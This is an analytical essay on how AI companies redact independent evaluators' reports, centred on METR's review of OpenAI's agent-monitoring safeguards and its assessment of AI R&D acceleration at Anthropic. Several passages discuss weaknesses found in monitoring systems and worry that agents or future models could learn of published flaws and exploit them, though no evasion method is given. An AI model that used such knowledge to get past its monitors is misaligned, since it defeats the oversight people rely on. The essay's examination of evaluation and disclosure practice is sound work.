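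A simpler explanation is that nobody thought the public account was very important. METR and OpenAI had designed the exercise to help OpenAI's staff and to find out whether deep access could work, and the public was going to get only a short post anyway. OpenAI has since agreed to more generous terms for similar work. Apollo Research's new assessment covers whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against the company, and the terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

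## What does a reader lose when redactions cannot be described?

A redaction withholds facts from readers. When the evaluator cannot describe the redaction, readers also lose the evaluator's judgement of whether those facts mattered, though either loss can happen without the other.

Readers of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic never saw the estimate of the computation behind Claude Opus 4, but they knew that METR had relied on it, so they could take the gap into account when judging the report. If a company removes only two employees' names and a server address from an evaluator's report, and the evaluator may not comment on the redactions, readers lose no fact they could use. But they don't know that, so they have to read the report as warily as one that is missing a serious finding. The company also gets no credit for removing so little.

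### What an endorsement cannot cover

METR's endorsement of each published finding protects readers against false statements, but not against omissions. Suppose a surveyor reports that a house has a sound roof, new wiring and cracked foundations, but the seller can cut findings before the buyer reads the report. If the seller cuts the finding about the foundations, the surveyor can still honestly endorse the other two, but the buyer won't learn about the cracks from the report.

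If a seller removes the section on foundations from a house survey, the surveyor can still endorse the remaining findings, but none of them covers the foundations. The buyer needs a statement about the missing part, such as "the seller removed nothing that should affect your decision". In the July exercise, METR needed OpenAI's consent to publish a statement like that about the redactions.

METR could presumably have refused to publish a badly misleading summary, so its decision to publish is some evidence that it did not consider the summary badly misleading. But refusing would also have denied readers the rest of the summary, and an evaluator would probably accept a fair amount of omission before doing that.

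### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reader should infer from an evaluator's silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company removed something important to a review's conclusions. Among 1,000 such reviews, 200 would be missing something important and 800 would not.

If an honest evaluator is free to speak, it says which kind of review this is. The reader's 20% becomes either zero or 100%.

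If the evaluator must stay silent in every case, all 1,000 reviews look the same in this respect, so the chance stays at 20%. The reader learns nothing from the silence, but has no reason to take it as a bad sign.

Now suppose the evaluator always asks to describe the redactions, and the company agrees 90% of the time when nothing important is missing and 30% of the time when something is. The company then refuses in 80 of the 800 harmless cases and 140 of the 200 important ones. If a review doesn't describe its redactions, the chance that it is missing something important is therefore 140 / 220, or about 64%.

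This arrangement gives readers an answer in 780 of the 1,000 reviews, while compulsory silence would give them none, so it isn't simply worse for them. But of the 200 reviews in which something important is missing, readers hear about only 60.

The jump from 20% to 64% depends on how much more often the company refuses when it has something to hide. In the example, it refuses 70% of the time in important cases and 10% in harmless ones, so a refusal is seven times as likely when something important is missing. If a company's lawyers refuse every description out of habit, the chance stays at 20%. The result also depends on the starting figure, and a reader who began at 5% would end at about 27%.

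The calculation also assumes that the evaluator always asks. If it asks only half the time, perhaps because it expects a refusal or has a deadline, many harmless reviews are silent just because the evaluator didn't ask. Silence then raises the chance to only about 28%.

| Terms and behaviour | What the reader sees | Chance that something important is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator free to speak | A statement | 0% or 100% |
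| Evaluator must always stay silent | Silence | 20% |
| Company must consent; evaluator always asks | Silence | About 64% |
| Company must consent; evaluator asks half the time | Silence | About 28% |
| Company must consent but refuses equally often in both cases | Silence | 20% |

An honest evaluator can still be wrong. If an evaluator fails to recognise one important removal in ten, 20 of the 820 reviews it declares clean are missing something important. That is only about 2.4%, so a fallible evaluator's assurance is still good evidence that nothing important was removed. A harder problem is that the evaluator and the reader may disagree about what is important. An engineer might consider a detail trivial that a regulator would want to know.

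The reader also has to know the terms. Someone who wrongly believes the evaluator is free to speak will be reassured by silence, reasonably assuming that an honest evaluator would have mentioned anything serious. That reader's 20% estimate will fall towards zero when it should have stayed the same or risen. People used to the redaction summary statements in METR's other reports could easily make this mistake with the October summary, especially if they skipped its account of the terms.

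The terms of the July exercise most resemble the case in which the company must consent, but the 64% figure is not an estimate about OpenAI. Nobody outside knows whether METR asked to publish a general description, or how often OpenAI would agree to one. OpenAI accepted a redaction summary statement in the Hugging Face report that August. If it did so voluntarily, it looks like a company that consents when its removals are harmless, which makes the lack of a similar statement in October slightly more worrying. If METR never asked for one in October, its absence is not evidence. The missing statement might reasonably make a reader a little more suspicious, but not three times as suspicious.

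### Why silence does not always give a company away

Economists have a well-known argument that companies can be expected to volunteer this kind of information even when no rule requires it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, developed it for sellers who know more than their buyers.

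Suppose ten sellers have goods of different quality, one at each level from 1 to 10. Each can prove the quality of its goods or say nothing, but cannot lie. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the sellers at 6 to 10 do better by speaking. Buyers then assume an average of 3 for the rest, so the sellers at 4 and 5 speak too. The average among the silent drops to 2, then to 1.5. In the end only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to speak, so buyers can safely assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

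A company that had removed nothing important from a report would want the evaluator to say so, so readers could assume that something important had been removed whenever a report lacked such a statement. A formal right to describe redactions would then add little.

However, the argument rests on two strong assumptions, that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers are sure a silent seller has something it could reveal. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the second assumption. Investors in his model are unsure whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Investors mark the silent company down, but not as far as they would if they assumed the worst, because some silent managers have nothing to tell.

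Readers of the October summary are in much the same position as Dye's investors. They cannot tell whether a company refused a description or was never asked for one. The 28% in the table comes from this kind of uncertainty. Public suspicion is a poor substitute for an evaluator's right to speak, because the uncertainty benefits a company with something to hide at the expense of companies that were never asked.

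### A case in which METR could speak

METR had that right a few months later, when it reviewed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, two weeks after the OpenAI summary.

METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

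METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what this included: measurements from several stages of training, scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also had no direct access to the unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR had not asked for it.

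Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. AP (2026) summarized this more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The team's conclusion covers only tasks that someone can state clearly and whose results can be graded, which excludes much of the work of running a research laboratory.

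Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, about as broad a power as OpenAI had in July. But METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. At the very top of the assessment, METR wrote that it was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

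Some companies would probably not have consented to that sentence, which is awkward for Anthropic and leads readers to ask what the evidence was. Under a rule like the one in July, readers might have received the same assessment without the sentence.

Without the statement on redactions, readers would have had good reason to misread METR's assessment. Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Readers would naturally have assumed that METR's conclusion rested on this figure, and might have dismissed the conclusion after finding fault with the index. The index does have faults, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data. Bot Mutiny reports that it falls to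 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

With the statement, readers know that METR also relied on evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR's words do not quite support it, because the most informative evidence available need not point to a higher number. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

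#### The estimate just below two

METR's second publication that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a rare example of what a reader can miss even when every published sentence is true. It covers a report that Anthropic issued in August. Anthropic had shared a private version of that report with METR.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".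 METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2, so a reader of the public report could not have known that the estimate was just below the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the threshold might already have been crossed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An evaluator could still have endorsed the public sentence in good conscience, because it was true.

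Anthropic thought the true figure was probably below two, so the public wording matched its best guess. But the public version left out the uncertainty, which is most of what a reader needs to know when a figure is near a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

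The 1.97 figure was derived from a private document, so Anthropic could have removed it and evidently chose not to. If Anthropic had removed it, METR could still have described the redaction, perhaps by writing that the private version contained estimates closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. Readers would then have known the gist of the disagreement but not the number.

### What a description cannot replace

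In the November assessment, METR told readers that they depended on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Two claims in the assessment show the difference. Readers can dispute the figure of 1.9 and propose another, because METR published several ways of analysing the index and the results they give. It is harder to propose an alternative to METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh these explanations, so they can accept or doubt the 80% but have little basis for a better estimate.

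Readers face the same difficulty with predictions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding about bottlenecks may be the most important one in the assessment for anyone planning for 2027, and it is also among the hardest to check.

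Members of the METR team saw the same evidence but were not unanimous about the doubling. An outside expert might well side with the minority or notice something both sides missed, but a description of the redactions cannot give that expert the evidence needed to do so.

METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to withhold. Even an evaluator that is free to discuss redactions may therefore be able to tell readers only that something important is missing from a certain part of the argument. Readers then know to be careful, but not whether the missing information should make them more or less confident in the argument.

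Reports can also lack information that the evaluator never received, and a statement that covers only redactions would leave out those gaps. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary of the assessment on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, reports that the contract had included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped it from the scope partway through. Readers know this only because METR told them separately.

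## What reasons do companies have for withholding findings?

OpenAI's reasons for individual redactions in the July exercise are not public, but the company wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy".

It makes sense to show a company the draft so it can point out factual errors, but the evaluator can correct these without letting the company remove text. Confidentiality covers several separate concerns: attackers could use the details of a flaw, rivals could copy trade secrets, some information belongs to other people, and evaluators might leak what they learn. Any of these can justify removing a passage, but stopping the evaluator from saying, in general terms, that something is missing and whether it mattered needs further justification.

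In some cases, nobody may have argued that describing a redaction is dangerous. OpenAI also published excerpts from its agreements with assessors who test models before release. In one, confidential information includes the assessor's own work, "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", and almost anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business. An evaluator who signs wording like this needs permission to describe a redaction. The July contract may have been different, but standard wording could explain METR's position just as well as a specific fear about the monitoring system.

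### Flaws that attackers could use

Security is the easiest reason to accept. A company can publish a withheld detail later, but it cannot undo publication. The possible attackers include OpenAI's own agents, some of which can search the web. Developers also train new models on text from the internet, so a future agent could learn about a published flaw during training.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to ordinary software bugs. It asks people who report flaws in its systems not to publicise the details "while we are working on a fix", and promises to keep the report confidential too. The request applies only until the company finishes the fix.

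Security researchers call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes. Many finders set a deadline, because a maker that controlled the timing could delay both the patch and the disclosure indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

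If OpenAI's disclosure period had started on 11 August, the last day of the exercise, CERT's 45 days would have ended on 25 September and Project Zero's 90 days on 9 November. By 22 October, OpenAI had told METR that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR has not checked this claim. A further 30 days from that date would have ended on 21 November. Under either convention, METR could have published the technical details of those weaknesses by the end of November.

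There are some good reasons not to apply software disclosure deadlines mechanically. A patch may close one route of attack and leave a similar one open, and a description of the fixed flaw can show how the rest of the system works. Other AI companies may also have the same flaw in their own monitoring. Publication would alert attackers at the same time as those companies' engineers, so the evaluator or OpenAI would need to contact the companies privately first.

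The public also has less use for the details. People who run flawed software need to know about the flaw so that they can protect themselves, but nobody outside OpenAI can do anything about a flaw in its monitoring system. Outsiders need enough information to judge how well the company is managing the risk, and a general description is often nearly as good for that as a technical one. On the other hand, OpenAI does not need the extra 30 days, which are meant for users who are slow to install updates, because it runs its own monitoring system and can apply a patch itself.

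The security reason for withholding findings weakens after a patch, though it may not disappear immediately. The narrowest term that addresses it would let the company redact the technical details until a set time after the fix, preferably a fix that an outsider has confirmed, and would require a specific reason for any extension.

Project Zero's practice suggests that the security reason does not usually justify silence about the redaction itself. In July 2025 the team began announcing, about a week after it reports a flaw, which company and product the flaw affects, when it made the report and when the disclosure deadline expires. It withholds anything that would help someone find the flaw. The comparison is imperfect because a monitoring system is much smaller than a product such as an operating system, so naming it would tell an attacker more about where to look. But Project Zero announces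 flaws that are still unfixed, while a statement summarizing redactions need not mention a flaw at all.

OpenAI also keeps some freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its policy does not commit it to strict publication timelines, and in certain circumstances it may inform outside bodies, or even the public, without the maker's consent. It describes its usual approach as "non-public first, unless the details demand otherwise". METR had no comparable freedom when it found flaws in July. OpenAI could fairly reply that METR found them only because OpenAI had let it in, and that a company would admit fewer outside reviewers if they could publish technical details over its objections. That is a decent argument for letting the company control the details for a while.

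An expiring redaction would burden the company. Someone would have to track the dates and recheck the text, and the company might face a second round of bad publicity months after the first. It would also come under pressure to finish its patches on time, though that would benefit everyone else. OpenAI already accepts part of the idea. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The protocols that OpenAI announced in November for its newer reviews have a section on "responsible disclosure periods". METR's description of the July terms gives no end date for any redaction.

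### Trade secrets and raw model reasoning

A rival could copy from a single paragraph a training method that took a company months of expensive experiments to discover. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), also describes OpenAI as defending cuts that protect confidential information.

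Trade secret law gives companies another reason to be strict. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it loses that status once it becomes public. A company's lawyer therefore has reason to reject even a harmless-looking paragraph, because publishing it would not benefit the company and might end protection for valuable information.

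Raw model reasoning, which many current models write out before they answer or act, is a less obvious kind of secret. Evaluators value this text because it can show why an agent did something, but OpenAI generally does not show it to users in full. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 post that introduced the company's first model of this kind, listed "competitive advantage" among the reasons. A rival with enough of this text could train its own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. For safety, OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which meant leaving the model free to write things there that the company would not want to show users.

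Under one of the contract excerpts OpenAI published, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so under that wording METR would have needed approval to quote any of its reasoning. OpenAI evidently allowed some quotation, because METR illustrated its account of a typical agent with extracts from the reasoning of three agents.

That seems a sensible place to draw the line. Distillation takes a large amount of text, so a few sentences are almost useless for it. Those sentences may, however, be the best evidence an evaluator has about an agent's motives. Concern about competitors therefore supports limiting the length of extracts much better than it supports banning them. If a particular sentence might give away a product or a training technique, the company could remove it.

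A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that trade secrets can also be evidence about safety, and that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, how a company trained a model may be directly relevant to whether the model has learned to hide its intentions. It is equally legitimate for the company to withhold the method and for readers to want it.

The narrowest redaction term for such cases is to describe the removed material by category. An evaluator could write that the company removed details of a training method and identify the conclusion that depends on them. Readers would then know which conclusion to treat with care, and a rival would learn only that the company has a training method. The company gives up very little beyond some of its lawyers' time, unless the description is embarrassing.

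An expiry date works less well for trade secrets, because some stay valuable for years. Another of OpenAI's contract excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is also a long time in this field, and by then the full report on the July monitoring system would be mostly of historical interest.

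### Information that belongs to other people

A company may not have the right to release everything an evaluator sees. A log of an agent's work might include a customer's files, a supplier's prices or an employee's private messages. The company may have promised to keep these confidential, or privacy law may require it to. In the Hugging Face investigation, some of the evidence concerned an attack on another company's systems, and that company has its own interest in what outsiders can read about those systems. METR (2026) also mentions models to which governments restrict access, in describing how it classifies sensitive data.

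Privacy is a strong reason to remove names and private material, but the evaluator can often replace them instead. "A customer in the health sector" is usually as informative as the customer's name. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could ask for information to be anonymised or removed, and anonymising it preserves more information for the reader.

Protecting third parties' information is a very weak reason for not disclosing that a report was redacted. If an evaluator writes that the company removed third-party information and that none of it affected the conclusions, no customer is worse off. The exception is a relationship that is itself secret, such as work for an intelligence agency, but even then a category like "third-party information" would normally be vague enough. The company would have to sort its redactions by reason, which it should do anyway.

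A company may want to withhold employees' remarks because staff might speak less openly to an evaluator if they expected to be quoted in a public report, and because an individual employee can be wrong about what the company does. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI therefore has to decide, point by point, whether to vouch for what its staff said.

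### Evaluators who work with rivals or get hacked

Only a few organisations can do this work, and most of the leading AI companies want the same ones. According to the people who spoke to Reuters, the companies worry that evaluators working inside one lab could carry its secrets to another. This could happen without any dishonesty. Rein, for example, tested Anthropic's monitoring early in 2026 and OpenAI's in July, and he couldn't be expected to forget Anthropic's design before examining OpenAI's.

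Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would not have affected Rein, whose two visits were months apart. A waiting period between companies would have affected him, and OpenAI's November protocols have a section on "cool off periods". But waiting periods keep scarce experts idle, and Rein was presumably valuable to OpenAI partly because he had seen a similar system before. The companies have also discussed having staff observe the visitors as they work, and OpenAI already had an escort with the two researchers in July.

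Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026 and described both on 31 August. In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in the server's app silently turned off the login check, which left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker got in, stole a key to one developer's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The theft was hard to notice because the developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and because METR was used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from its own large evaluations.

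The incident in May came closer to exposing confidential material. Hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to the most advanced models, systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, a transcript viewer on METR's public site had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. The viewer's database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the viewer offline and paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

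METR and its security consultants concluded that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but METR still called them near-misses. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public applications from its internal systems and expanded its monitoring. To the best of its knowledge, nobody accessed its most sensitive class of information, which includes training processes, release dates and internal incidents at AI companies.

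This is fairly reassuring about METR, but a company that read it could reasonably decide not to have a detailed list of its own flaws stored on METR's servers. METR alerted the developer whose credits the thief had used but did not name it publicly, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of the incidents when it agreed to the July terms. Either way, the possibility of a hack is a good reason to redact METR's internal copy, because an attacker who broke into METR could find at most the version that OpenAI had already redacted.

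The risk of leaks justifies little beyond limiting what leaves OpenAI's premises. A thief could steal material an evaluator holds, and a researcher who moves to a rival could share what they remember, but omitting a sentence about redactions from the public summary reduces neither risk. The narrowest term would combine a limit on what leaves the premises with permission for a few more people at METR to read the full text there. This would take some OpenAI staff time, and slightly more people would know the secrets, but METR's leaders could then check the evidence behind a finding before endorsing it.

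The incidents are also a small test of whether an organisation can discuss its own flaws after fixing them. METR published its account less than four months after the May attack began. It disclosed that it had first shown the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

### When a description gives something away

The best argument for restricting descriptions comes partly from METR's own rules for protecting confidential information. METR (2026) lists "Confirming we don't have access to something" among the easy mistakes its staff should avoid, because it "reveals information by exclusion". If a METR researcher denies having access to four companies' unreleased models and then declines to comment on a fifth, the listener has reason to think METR has access to the fifth company's models.

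Statements about redactions can work in the same way. If an evaluator always says so when nothing important is missing, readers, including attackers and rivals, can infer from the first report without that statement that something important was removed. To protect one real secret, the company would have to refuse to allow the statement every time, even when it had nothing to hide. US government agencies do this when they "neither confirm nor deny" that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response.

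More detailed descriptions of what was removed carry more risk. If an evaluator wrote that a company had removed a section on agents that make telephone calls, competitors would have a good idea of what the company planned to sell next. Descriptions that are harmless on their own could also reveal plans when read together, since a rival can compare one year's list with the next and see when a new category appears.

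In the most serious case, the company needs to hide the fact that a flaw exists. If an otherwise reassuring report opened with a note saying that the company had removed one finding that would change the overall conclusion, an attacker who had given up on the system might start looking again. The note could do real harm if the company had not yet fixed the flaw.

But that is an argument for the evaluator to delay publishing the note until the company has fixed the flaw. If the fix will take many months, the public arguably has an even stronger claim to know. During the delay, the evaluator could hold back the whole report so that nobody reads a reassuring version and believes it is complete. The company would lose the good publicity of an early report, and readers would have to wait.

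Addressing the other risks requires controlling how detailed a description is. Before the work starts, the evaluator and the company could agree on a short list of broad categories and a standard sentence on whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Every report would include that sentence, with a yes or a no, and the company would have no occasion to refuse it after seeing the findings.

These reasons don't fit the July exercise especially well. The existence of the weaknesses was not secret, and OpenAI allowed some statements about redactions that summer. There may have been some other fact that would have been harmful even to mention, but a right to refuse every description is a very broad way to protect it.

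### An itemised list

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem. In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, claiming that the documents were exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. Vaughn could not dispute this because he had not seen the documents, and the judges did not want to search through so many pages without help. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required the government to itemise what it was withholding and match each part to a specific justification.

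Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index. It typically identifies each withheld document or passage, names the exemption and explains why it applies, without revealing the protected content. As a private company, OpenAI has no duty to write one for METR's readers, but an evaluator could use the same format. Here is an invented example for a review of a monitoring system.

| What the company removed | Reason | Did it matter to the conclusions? | When the redaction ends |
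|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages on how one weakness works | Security | No; the report states its effect | 30 days after the evaluator confirms the fix |
| A paragraph on how the company trained the monitoring model | Trade secret | Yes; the estimate of reliability depends on it | Review after two years |
| The names of three employees | Privacy | No | Never |

An attacker would gain very little from this table, but a reader would learn that the reliability estimate rests partly on hidden evidence and that the other two redactions are harmless. The reader would learn this mostly from the third column, which is not part of a normal Vaughn index and which only the evaluator can credibly fill in.

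Agencies sometimes write index entries too vague to explain anything, and a company could do the same. A judge can order an agency to try again or can read the documents in private, but METR's readers have nobody to appeal to. If even the index would reveal too much, a court can accept a fuller version that the requester never sees. An evaluator would need something similar for its hardest cases.

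The list would take a company some hours or days to prepare, depending on how much it had cut. Anthropic has already done much of this work by marking each redaction in its sabotage risk reports and giving reasons. The larger drawback for a company is that it could no longer be vague, because each "yes" in the third column could prompt questions from journalists or customers.

### Someone else to settle disputes

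A list does not help if the company and the evaluator disagree about whether a passage is secret. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule is useful, but a finding can be both confidential and unfavourable, and someone then has to decide which was the reason for the redaction.

Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, disputes about redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then, if necessary, to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. It can therefore compare the redacted and unredacted versions, which nobody outside OpenAI except the two researchers could do in July. The committee is a better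 judge of a redaction than the employee who made it, but it is still part of OpenAI's governing structure, so a retired judge or a security expert acceptable to both sides would be more neutral.

Proposals for AI auditing tend to leave much of the evidence private and give outsiders other reasons to trust the result. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditors to have deep but secure access to companies' non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Publishing an audit's level would show readers how thorough it was without revealing the private evidence. Readers would still need a statement on redactions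 to know whether the company had cut something important from the report. Transluce plans to document the working conditions of its own pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make it easier to compare terms across reviews.

Other researchers hope to reduce the number of secrets evaluators have to see. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, which lose much of their value if the company sees them in advance. In principle, an evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model and learn only the result. This approach is better suited to measuring a model than to searching for mistakes nobody had thought to test for, which is what the July exercise did.

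Of these options, a neutral reviewer is the hardest on a company, which would have to pay another expert, wait for a decision, let one more person see its secrets and lose some disputes. But the reviewer would need to read only the disputed passages, and could do so on the company's devices, as Rein and Kaufman did. If OpenAI cut as little as the published summary suggests, the reviewer might have had only a handful of passages to read.

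## Can an evaluator be independent if the company controls what is published?

An evaluator's independence depends on at least four things: who pays it, what it gets to see, who decides its conclusions and who decides what it publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways and not others. A company pays its own financial auditor, for example, but an auditor that can't get enough evidence must say so in its opinion, and the company can't remove that statement. METR was in nearly the opposite position in the July exercise. It saw a great deal and probably took no money, but it could not describe OpenAI's redactions to readers without OpenAI's consent.

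### Money

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Cross mentions whether OpenAI paid METR or Redwood for the exercise. METR's general policy is to take no compensation for risk assessments, and noze quotes its statement that it took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation that summer. METR probably took no payment for the July exercise either, although it might not class a test designed mainly to help OpenAI's own staff as a risk assessment. Redwood's arrangement is unknown.

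Companies can also support an evaluator without paying it. METR states on its home page that AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so a company that cut them off would disrupt more of METR's work than its next review of that company. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI covered about $400,000 of model use. METR could have afforded that bill, which is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it announced in August. The total value of its free tokens is not public, but it may be large, judging by how long the theft of $600,000 in credits went unnoticed in the spring.

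According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Hardly any evaluator could pass a strict version of the operational test while working inside a company, using its devices and relying on its staff for answers. Anthropic's own arrangement doesn't fully meet the financial test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on donors and free tokens is in a stronger position than one paid by the company it examines.

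### Access

Rein and Kaufman had good access in the July exercise, where they could read the code and question the people who built the system. But they couldn't check whether any agent had exploited a certain weakness because their access was limited, and Bot Mutiny doesn't explain why it was.

Deep access tends to make independent publication harder. Someone who tests a model through its public interface may learn little about how the company monitors its agents, but can publish everything they find. Nearly everything Rein and Kaufman read was confidential, so almost all of their writing was open to redaction. An evaluator that insisted on publishing freely might get much less access.

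### Conclusions

METR also seems to have controlled its own conclusions, since no published account of the terms mentions OpenAI having the power to rewrite findings or approve the summary as a whole. "Editorial independence" normally means that the evaluator chooses its own methods, conclusions and wording.

METR adjusted the tone of its Hugging Face report after hearing OpenAI's comments, and it is not known whether it did the same here. It is also unclear who chose the two aims of the exercise. A company that chooses the aims has some influence over the conclusions, even if the evaluator is honest, because the evaluator cannot draw conclusions about something it did not examine. For instance, the exercise left out how often the monitor catches plainly visible misbehaviour, though there may have been a good technical reason for that.

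### Publication

METR had little independence over what it published. It had promised to keep its account brief, and OpenAI had sole discretion over redactions. Both terms would be tolerable if METR had also had the right to describe the redactions. It could then have told readers whether its account left out anything important because OpenAI wanted it removed.

### The argument from dependence

Critics of such terms argue that an evaluator that wants to keep doing this work has a reason to accept weak terms, and perhaps to be lenient, even if nobody is dishonest. The evaluator needs the company's agreement to get access, and a company that dislikes one review can refuse the next. The company also decides what is confidential. Some readers of the Hugging Face report made this argument bluntly, adding that OpenAI could also stop providing free tokens.

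The critics are right that access is voluntary, and a company can refuse a nonprofit evaluator just as it can refuse a government one. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

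Defenders of the July terms can plausibly reply that OpenAI might not have let anyone in on better ones. In July neither company had yet made its public pledges about outside evaluators, and METR had little bargaining power. By November OpenAI had agreed that Apollo Research and Transluce could tell the public about limits on their work, which shows that it could accept such terms, but the July exercise may have helped to reassure it. METR could have been right to accept the July terms, but that doesn't mean they gave it independence.

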